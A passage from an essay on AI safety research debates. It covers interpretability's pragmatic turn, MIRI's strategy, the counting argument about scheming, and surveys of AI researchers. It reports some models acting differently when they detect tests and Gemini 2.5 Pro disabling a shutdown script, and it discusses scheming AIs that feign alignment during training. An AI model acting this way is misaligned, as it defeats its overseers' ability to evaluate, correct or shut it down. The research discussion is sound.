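Nanda, a leading expert, wrote his post in response to Amodei's essay, which he first took to claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He argued against that claim, then reread the essay, found that Amodei had not explicitly gone that far, and corrected his post.

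If high reliability had been Nanda's operative reason, he should have left or changed what he was doing. He stayed and argued that interpretability was still worth funding as one imperfect safeguard among several, especially for powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". By then, the field had grown over five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds.

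### Google DeepMind changes direction

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had also changed its research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead work on problems it expected to matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and measure its progress with practical tests.

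One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. At first, the researchers tried to reduce the error in the rebuilt activity while keeping the descriptions short. They succeeded but didn't know what a smaller error meant. Zero error would have been ideal but seemed unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable. They felt they had learned little in the first six months.

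The researchers learned more about autoencoders once they tried to use them for specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget dangerous knowledge. They did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about. But Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

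His favourite example came from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was in a test, and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two, called a steering vector, from the model's activity while it took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

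Anthropic's researchers did not need to understand most of what the model was doing, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts. Subtracting the vector could also have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it, if the vector contained some concept related to misbehaviour, but Google DeepMind thought this unlikely.

The team now wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can measure this yet, because those models don't exist. A proxy task is something researchers can try today that gives a clear result, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would make researchers believe they had got closer to the North Star.

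The task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, then asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

Proxy tasks can mislead people too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss every serious lie. This is another example of Goodhart's law, the problem that led Wentworth to look for True Names. The DeepMind team proposes checking the task against the North Star regularly and replacing it when progress on the task no longer reflects progress toward the North Star.

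The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and the researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the model. They found that it was confused because its instructions told it both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once they added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

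### What the change reveals

Before the change, according to a footnote in the announcement, the team hoped to help AGI go well, but its "main focus in practice" was general deep understanding. Nanda said in his talk that the field had become anchored on a particular theory of change, in which researchers reverse-engineer a model so completely that they can be sure it contains no deception. If so, deep understanding was meant to make it possible to catch dangerous AI, and the public argument about safety and the team's interest in science were closer than they look.

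The team changed its projects when it stopped believing that researchers were making enough progress towards complete understanding. That belief was therefore a crux for those projects, but not for working on AI safety, or even for using the skills of interpretability researchers.

A sceptic could say that the team found a new justification for keeping the same jobs. The researchers chose their new problems partly by asking what people like them are good at. They also now count work as interpretability if it involves either a model's internals or an attempt to explain its behaviour, whereas they used to require both. Wentworth's Carol also found a new justification whenever she lost an old one. The team denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, but outsiders cannot check this.

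Better evidence on the other side is that the researchers made a prediction about sparse autoencoders, reported that it had mostly failed, and moved effort away from a method they had worked on for most of a year. They came closer to saying in advance what would change their minds than MIRI's leaders did when they closed the agent foundations team, though the prediction concerned one technique and not the whole agenda.

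The announcement lists two of the team's beliefs as "load-bearing": that making AGI go well is the priority, and that the work should pay off within about ten years. But the researchers say they would follow roughly the same approach if they had other goals, and would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away. The new approach seems to depend instead on the belief that research with frequent practical tests makes faster progress than research without them.

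DeepMind's team thinks that most findings about a current model are not directly useful for safety, because future models will be too different, and that the main value of such findings is to show which methods work. This conflicts with the claim the invented researcher made to a colleague at the start, that findings from today's models would hold for later ones. She could accept the team's view and continue her work, but she would have to choose her projects differently.

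### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where he argued that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. Programmers can look for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals very little. With a debugger, they can inspect the program's state directly and see that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thought full understanding would help similarly when two explanations of an AI's behaviour predict the same outputs.

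His other reason, which was close to the invented researcher's, was that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

Gao also rejected the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace the parts of a model they claim to understand with their explanation and measure how much worse the model gets. On the strictest versions of such tests, every existing technique scores "precisely zero", which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. On weaker tests, he saw rapid progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than 1,500 channels, spread across over two dozen attention heads, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite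 fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of interpreting existing ones.

A commenter asked what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim was only to give more reliable answers than other methods, the commenter couldn't see how seeking full understanding differed from the pragmatic approach.

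Another commenter offered a better explanation of the disagreement. Pragmatic methods give developers a signal that something is wrong, but using that signal to change the model gives the model an incentive to hide the problem. Ambitious methods might resist this better and let people correct the cause. They were promising because they could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. On this account, the two sides could agree about the current state of the research and still disagree about how long they have, or how much AI will speed up the work.

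### Useful or true

Interpretability researchers were also under pressure to show results outside AI safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts wrote that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed judging the work by whether it helps people do something other than interpretability. They rate research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. A paper that only suggests its results "could inform safety research" would score low on both.

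Some researchers have criticized the field's incentives, since a paper can get published for a new method without showing that the method is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the papers submitted had at least one reviewer complain that the work was not actionable enough. They also cited a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

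Orgad and colleagues still wanted room for exploratory work, because later researchers have built useful methods on it. They also kept a strong version of the public argument, writing that without interpretability nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned. They may be right, but interpretability might still be unable to establish it, and Nanda had come to doubt that any current method could.

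A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the pragmatic approach combined two aims that don't fit together, teaching people how a model works and improving a safety measure, since research can do either without the other. In the critic's view, requiring researchers to use a model's internals and also beat simple methods that don't use them adds work, and only the projects that improve the measure survive. The critic's example was a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers warned that the description may include things that are not there. DeepMind's team would probably answer that a researcher can test an explanation by using it to make a prediction, which need not concern safety.

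The argument matters for how newcomers understand the field as well as for the field's methods. If reviewers reward practical uses, a researcher who mainly wants to understand neural networks has a reason to present her work as a safety tool.

### A pitch Christiano refused to make

Paul Christiano faced the same temptation after he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces an answer for a different reason than usual, even if nobody understands the usual reason. In an online discussion, an interpretability researcher urged people in AI safety to take more interest in present-day uses. He expected that a tool that could find subtle misalignment would also find other faults, such as those that make self-driving cars crash.

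Christiano agreed that present-day uses were worthwhile, but did not want anyone to support ARC because of them. He mainly worried about two problems. An AI might see the world so differently from people that it answers their questions by working out what a human would say rather than what is true. It might also know that it is being tested and behave differently once it is free to act. He did not expect either problem to be serious in self-driving cars, whose developers can check the facts and have much more pressing problems.

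He said that anyone who judged ARC's research as an attempt to make current systems more reliable should find it strange and ask why ARC didn't simply study which failures matter most for cars and try to fix them. He could argue for ARC's theoretical approach even on those terms, but he thought that argument was much weaker and did not really believe it.

The easier argument might have won him more support, but he thought gaining support through that confusion would be somewhat dishonest and bad for the research. Many of ARC's technical choices made no sense as work on cars, and reviewers who thought cars were the goal would have pushed him to change them.

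## What happens when outsiders criticise the public argument

Christiano did not want anyone to support ARC's research for a reason he didn't believe in. When researchers do teach such a reason and a critic refutes it, they reply that they never relied on it and continue their work. The critic sees no cause to reconsider either, and may suspect them of inventing the reason they now give.

### A worked example

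Suppose the hypothetical interpretability researcher's public argument, about catching lies, is sound with probability 0.5, and the argument she relies on, about checking theories, is independently sound with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the work is worthwhile if at least one of them is sound. Both arguments fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the work is worthwhile with probability 0.65.

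A critic then proves that nobody can detect lies from a model's internals. Only B is left, and the probability falls to 0.30.

| Person judging the work | Before the proof | After the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student who knows only A | 0.50 | 0 |
| The researcher, who counts only B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Someone who weighs both | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The student used to be more confident in the work than the researcher and now thinks it is worthless. If she explains B to him, his confidence should rise to 0.30. It may not, because someone who was rationalising would also produce a new argument at this point.

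The researcher can ignore the proof only because A and B are independent, and two arguments for the same work seldom are. Suppose both require that people can interpret a model's internal activity correctly, which has probability 0.6. If they can, suppose A holds with probability 5/6 and B, independently, with probability 1/2. The overall probabilities are still 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. If she learns only that A has failed, B's probability drops to 0.1, because A's failure makes it less likely that people can interpret the activity. If the critic's proof shows that they can't, B's probability drops to zero. If the proof concerns only lies, it stays at 0.3. So besides replying "that was never my argument", she has to say which premise the critic refuted and whether her own argument needs it.

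### Bostrom's argument and its successors

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which introduced many people to AI risk. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) pointed out that Bostrom's case relies on a sharp jump in AI capabilities. Bostrom feared that a single AI would become powerful enough to override everyone else. To do so, it would have to be far ahead of every other AI, which is hard to imagine if they all improve gradually. He also feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Without a jump, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, and could learn from those failures.

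By 2019 other arguments had become prominent. Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, thought that misaligned AIs could gradually push human values aside even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others worried that criminals or governments would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski found these arguments generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and could not always tell which ones motivated people.

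He sketched three attitudes among people who care mainly about the long-term future. Some work on AI because they expect a jump, and some for reasons that don't require one. Others think a jump is possible and see no other way to affect the long-term future, so its exact probability makes no difference to them. A critic who showed that a jump was improbable would change only the first group's plans, though people in all three groups might recommend Bostrom's book to a newcomer.

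A commenter thought that Adamczewski had left out a common attitude. Someone may put the chance of a jump at, say, 20% and still consider that high enough to act on. The jump is a crux for her, because she would switch to other work if her estimate fell far enough. But she already agrees with a critic who argues that a jump probably won't happen.

Another commenter's own reason for working on AI safety was that AI will have large effects and it is worth trying to make them good. This person expected people to deal with gradual misalignment if it arose, but based that mostly on a general faith in humanity and wanted a better explanation of how they would do so. Refuting Bostrom's arguments would not weaken this reason, and neither would refuting most of the newer ones.

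The public argument may also have shifted without any individual abandoning theirs. One reader suggested that some people had always feared misuse, but that the AI safety community had only recently begun to count them as members. If so, an outsider who compared the public arguments of 2014 and 2019 would mistake the group's growth for researchers changing their story.

The same discussion shows why outsiders find this hard to sort out. One reader guessed that the document had already been discussed at length in private, as a Google doc. Some of its open questions seemed to have fairly obvious answers, and the reader couldn't tell whether nobody had suggested them or Adamczewski had heard them and found them inadequate. This uncertainty, along with Adamczewski's apparent absence from the discussion, made the reader reluctant to comment. The reader knew the community well enough to know about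 its Google docs, and a stranger would have known even less about any earlier discussion.

### Was recursive self-improvement only for teaching?

An AI that can improve its own design might use its new abilities to improve itself further, and so on. MIRI's staff wrote a great deal about this process, which they called recursive self-improvement. In 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky why he had spent so much time on it, and whether this reflected poor reasoning about advanced AI.

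Soares answered for MIRI the next year in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, an essay with his colleague Rob Bensinger. They argued that the critics had forgotten whom MIRI was arguing with. Around 2010, most people who discussed human-level AI thought it was impossible, or would never far exceed people, or would naturally be good. The economist Robin Hanson held that humanity's power lay in its culture, which no single superintelligence could outstrip. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to keep improving at their usual pace even after AI joined the research. Soares and Bensinger wrote that self-improvement was a simple reason to think AI could far surpass people, and that it did not commit MIRI to the view that AI would do so by rewriting its own code.

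Soares granted that, before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky's top guess had been a "seed AI", a small, clean program that understands itself well enough to take over the work of improving itself. But Soares didn't think this was the main reason for all the discussion. He also admitted that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go.

A commenter replied that this history left out something important about MIRI, which began as the Singularity Institute. Around 2006, according to its website, it was seeking funding for a long-term project to build a recursively self-improving AI. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the organization the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He described a small team that gains some deep insights, works in a basement for a while, and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

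These records are stronger evidence than Soares's recollection, because he joined the field in 2013 or 2014 and says he wasn't there for the earlier debates. The argument would also have passed the refutation test in 2006, because a proof that no AI could improve itself would have forced the institute to drop the project it was raising money for.

The website is imperfect evidence, since an appeal to donors is itself a kind of public argument. It also doesn't show that Soares was wrong about how MIRI's staff used the idea in debate, because they could have planned to build such a system and also found it a useful answer to Kurzweil. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later dispute about the institute's strategy, one person argued that Yudkowsky had decided somewhat separately to try to build a safe AI and to warn people about superintelligence. The commenter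 had not been around at the time either, and described the comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy.

Anyone can say that an argument was only for teaching once it has started to look bad, and they may well believe it, because people often misremember their own reasons. The claim can still be checked against plans, budgets and messages between colleagues from the time, which should make sense without the argument if it was only for teaching. The institute's plans did not make sense without it.

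Soares and Bensinger complained in turn that critics kept announcing that MIRI's theories had failed without asking what MIRI had predicted. Soares had been offering since 2015 to give his predictions in advance, but few people had accepted. Another commenter thought the essay didn't engage with the basic disagreement. Sceptics could accept that AI would eventually surpass people and still ask why it should become good at AI research much earlier than at other kinds of work.

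### The counting argument

In 2024 two critics took on an argument that its own author preferred in another form. It concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later pursue goals its developers don't want. Joe Carlsmith had set out one version in a long report, *Scheming AIs*:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
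2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it will play along for now.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. In his "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

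Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has seen the answers to six out of ten yes-or-no questions could answer the other four in 2⁴ = 16 ways, only one of which is entirely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get at least one question wrong 15 times out of 16.

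Their real example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 has about 430 million digits, and the share that would get even half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet such networks do learn to add. Training can also reach bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to these bad networks and ended at a network that was 98.5% accurate.

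Belrose and Pope objected that the public argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Most philosophers reject this principle because its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less.

Before the critics published, Carlsmith told them in comments on a draft that he found the hazy argument the most compelling. They added a section arguing that it failed for the same reason, since there are also "lots of ways" for a network to memorise its training data and learn nothing. This exchange went better than usual, because the critics found out which version Carlsmith relied on and answered it in print.

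Carlsmith was not persuaded. He gave the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows only this should think it fairly likely that Bob ate Chinese food. They then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong prediction about his leisure, but Carlsmith didn't see why that should make anyone confident that Bob avoided Chinese restaurants. Similarly, it may have been reasonable to expect networks to memorise until experiments showed otherwise. To dismiss scheming, he wanted evidence that training actively favours models that don't scheme.

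He welcomed the criticism and wrote that if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus, this would be an important update to his estimate of AI risk, so they are at least part of a crux for him. But he pointed to two arguments in his report that the critics had not discussed. In one, a model happens to pick up a long-term goal during training and starts scheming once it understands its situation. In the other, training pushes a model towards the nearest high-scoring goal, which may be a schemer's. Belrose and Pope did briefly give other reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Even so, an estimate of 0.1% is very low when two arguments remain unanswered, and it looks a little like the student's drop from 0.5 to 0.

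Evan Hubinger, who had also argued that deceptive models were likely, said that the critics weren't rebutting his position, though he accepted that some people made the cruder argument. He had meant to count programs rather than functions, which are complete lists of inputs and outputs, and many more programs produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose that every program in the ten-question example is 20 bits long, and that the correct rule takes up 5 of them. The other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow the rule. If each of the 15 wrong patterns takes up 15 bits, only 2⁵ = 32 programs produce each one, for a total of 480. Almost 99% of the programs that fit the six known answers therefore get all ten right, so the parody no longer works.

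Counting programs does not settle whether schemers are more likely. A schemer can have a very simple goal, which makes schemers more likely, but it must also track both what is true and what it is pretending, which takes extra computation.

One commenter, exasperated by Hubinger's reply, said he had spent years in the field and discussed the critics' ideas with dozens of people, none of whom had mentioned counting programs. He asked how anyone was supposed to have known about the real argument. Hubinger answered that the argument about counting programs was not his real reason for expecting deception, and that he had brought in the formal version to show where the critics' mathematics went wrong. People then went back to a talk in which he had introduced the idea by asking how many models there are of each kind. The critics' defender thought this ambiguous. Another commenter said that words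 such as "bits" in arguments like this one ruled out counting functions, but also called the talk very hand-wavy. It remains unclear what Hubinger's listeners should have understood, but it is easier to see why they disagreed.

Some people did change their minds. One reader grudgingly rated the essay +9 because it seemed to make an important and underappreciated point. After someone explained how counting and simplicity are connected, the reader lowered the rating to +1.

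The argument also stayed in public use after critics attacked it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its website said that an AI may not pursue what it was trained to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". A commenter complained that this was the kind of argument the critics had attacked, and offered a counterexample. Researchers had trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes, it learned to go for the coin. The commenter still thought that superintelligence might kill everyone, but wanted people to hear arguments that didn't also imply that deep learning can't work. Someone else replied that bad outcomes far outnumber good ones even when simple outcomes are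 given extra weight. By then they were discussing how training behaves, a question that experiments can help answer.

### What surveys say about the audience

Safety researchers disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, 2021) asked people who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. The 75 who replied disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. A critic who refutes one scenario will therefore not address what many of these researchers worry about most.

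Many people outside that group have never encountered the arguments in detail. Field also asked the 111 experts, two thirds of them academics and about 9% safety researchers, how much they already knew about AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and of 58% for scalable oversight. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That is hard to reconcile with these answers, and 21% is more likely the share who knew it well or fairly well.

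The experts who were least concerned about catastrophe also tended to know the least about AI safety concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. An expert can also understand the idea of self-preservation without knowing the term. Many had formed a view without knowing the terms, since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

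*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey of AI researchers in general. In June and July 2024, the team invited almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

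The 97% of surveyed AI researchers who didn't name existential risk may still take it seriously, since each could name only one worry and no worry got more than 11%. Field reports that in an earlier survey, which asked conference authors directly about probabilities, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues think such questions force experts to predict things they don't know. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes. The survey that asked for one worry had a response rate under 8% and was only in English, and opinions may have changed since it was run in the summer of 2024.

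Neither survey asked people which argument they rely on and which they give to others, so neither directly measures the gap between the two. Both suggest that the typical critic in machine learning has encountered at most the public argument.

### Who should find the best version?

Late in 2025 the journalist Celia Ford blamed the field for part of this. Her article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own system for training people, funding work and publishing it, largely outside universities. Transformer, the AI publication that ran the article, disclosed that its own main funder also pays for much of this system.

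The researchers Ford interviewed mostly gave practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who by then ran the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, the agent foundations researcher, found it much easier to recruit people he already knew than to vet strangers from the internet. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

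These habits save time, but they also make the working arguments hard to find. An academic who wants to criticise the field may have to read years of forum posts and still miss what people settled in conversation. Better-written arguments would not by themselves have overcome academics' distrust, either. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their former attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

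One Transformer reader urged researchers who leave the politics to someone else to identify that person and make their research usable to them. Another thought the field communicated badly even when it tried to reach the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field excluded the public by design. It quotes Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, who says that people who talk about present-day harms may also believe in the more distant dangers.

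Critics inside the AI industry make a related complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with people who say their company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". Segerie could answer Nanda's list of reasons for interpretability entry by entry, but Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had no such list, so they chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to an official case.

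The book argues that training produces AIs with alien preferences, which will lead them to kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues objected that the evidence on the book's website, such as models that blackmail, cheat and flatter, shows recognisably human behaviour. They also saw no reason to expect a sudden change from AIs too weak to resist control to AIs strong enough to destroy humanity. If there are stages in between, they argued, developers can find problems and fix them, as they have with language models so far. Adamczewski had identified the same assumption of a sudden change in Bostrom's argument six years earlier.

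When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who was fairly convinced by the case for doom called the point about alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. On this view, an AI's preferences need only differ from everyone else's to be dangerous. The commenter agreed that the book's argument was not very strong, but thought that critics who want to answer the case for doom, and not just review a book, should assemble the best version of that case from several texts.

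Another commenter asked what the best version of the argument was, and where Yudkowsky and Soares had made it. The book was their latest statement and they had written it carefully, so even an academic reviewer would probably take it as the version to answer. Removing the claim about alien preferences produces a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject. The commenter conceded that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute AI safety researchers in general.

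Whether critics of a popular book must also consider arguments it leaves out depends on what they conclude. Reading the book is enough to show that it argues badly. But Barnett and colleagues also judged the risk itself, writing that the most plausible dangers are ones with direct precedents in existing systems, so they needed to consider the arguments the book omits. Still, critics can't answer a version of the argument that nobody has written down. The commenter who wanted them to look for a better version had sat down with friends after reading the book, found its flaws, and worked out how to repair them. When asked for the result, the commenter gave a short summary and said that, not being deep in AI safety, they weren't the right person to ask for the best version.

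## Effects on funders and on people entering the field

A critic who can't work out why an agenda matters can ignore it, but a funder has to decide whether to pay for it and a newcomer has to decide whether to spend years on it. Both usually have to decide before they have done enough of the work to judge the agenda from experience, so their decisions depend on what researchers tell them and how far they trust those researchers.

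### Guessing at MIRI's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, later the executive director of Open Philanthropy, met MIRI's leaders to talk about their strategy, which he and his friends had often called bad. Near the start of the transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he admits, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why."

Yudkowsky told him that civilisation was not going to make AI friendly on its own, so MIRI should find people who could solve the theoretical problems. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, agreed that somebody had to start on the technical work, but many of his reasons were different. He expected researchers to learn about strategy by trying to design safe systems. He also said that technical work attracted more brilliant people than strategy research did and was better received by academics. A funder who refuted Yudkowsky's argument could still have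 accepted much of Muehlhauser's.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI by its results. MIRI picked five recent ones, all on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Eight outside academics and four of the funder's technical advisers shared the reviewing. The advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes advisers' answers to a question about how MIRI thought each paper related to the risks of AI. One paper, about getting a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs, said almost nothing about safety, so the advisers had to supply the connection themselves. One adviser wrote that MIRI expected robust reasoning of any kind to resemble logical reasoning. Another thought MIRI imagined a powerful AI that proves theorems about the world.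 Both doubted that future AI would work like that.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the first account did not capture his thinking and the second misplaced the emphasis. He thought practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that can't work out everything that follows from what it knows.

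He agreed with the advisers that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI reasons. He thought they disagreed instead about how hard it would be to align such an AI without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Either question would make a good crux, but a reviewer could not have found either one in the paper.

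Soares also explained that MIRI's choice of problems depended on "inchoate mathematical intuitions", which he found very hard to pass on. His colleagues imagined designing an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for steps they still wouldn't know how to carry out. They seldom worked backwards from an imagined disaster.

He had correctly predicted that most outside reviewers would be lukewarm. Open Philanthropy reported that, apart from the theorem-prover paper, the reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. But MIRI had said that reviewers would probably react this way whether or not it was making progress. If so, the reviews were weak evidence either way, and Open Philanthropy could see no compelling alternative.

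### Dewey's hundred hours

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, reported that he and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD. They talked to MIRI and to their advisers, and drafted several versions. None of the drafts seemed to capture MIRI's views very well, or persuaded the people writing them, so Dewey fell back on a simpler case:

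1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore aim for a deep understanding of what they are doing, starting with such a description.

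This version is an argument for basic science on AI. It doesn't depend on decision theory, logical uncertainty or any particular way that an AI might fail, so a funder could accept every step and still give the money to some other kind of basic science.

Soares called it a decent summary, but he would have changed the third step to say that designers can make many early mistakes that look small but leave a system extremely hard to align. He compared these to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character, instead of recording its length at the start. Programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes.

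He also put less emphasis on unforeseen dangers than Dewey had, and said that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. This confused Dewey, who had come to believe that thinking about particular failures was the wrong way to understand HRAD. Soares's comments the year before could easily have given him that impression. MIRI answered that its staff had many predictable failures in mind, such as an AI that misleads its programmers, and expected work on each theoretical problem to help a little with many of them. After more than 100 hours, the funder was still learning what role foreseeable failures played in MIRI's choice of problems.

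Other people had the same trouble. One commenter suggested that MIRI might prefer HRAD because it wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe to almost zero, or to build an AI that could help create an ideal world. MIRI's Rob Bensinger said that neither aim played a role. Several readers thanked Dewey, a sceptic, for one of the clearest introductions to MIRI's work they had read.

### What the two credences mean

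Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible. This estimate assumes that HRAD is highly mature and that researchers have done relatively little other alignment work.

He had two main reasons for going no higher. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. HRAD had also won few strong supporters among AI researchers, even among those he thought most thoughtful about the risks.

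His credence fell from 20% to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account, and he considered the lower figure the relevant one for decisions. He was tentatively 75% confident that it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. It is reasonable that his 10% is higher than the 5% given by multiplying 20% by the remaining 25%, because, as he pointed out, HRAD would matter most if learning from people ran into serious trouble.

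Both credences leave out the possibility that MIRI would never produce a mature theory, so neither is the probability that funding HRAD would help.

One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it, and estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's. Christiano replied that his proposal was more concrete, since he was already writing code that people could criticise, and that many of its problems would eventually come up for MIRI too. Dewey said he had found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought his approach was promising than to understand anything about HRAD beyond the basic case.

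A funder has good reason to prefer an argument she can follow. But this preference counts against agendas that depend on judgement their researchers can't put into words, even when that judgement is good.

### Why the grants grew anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It considered and rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

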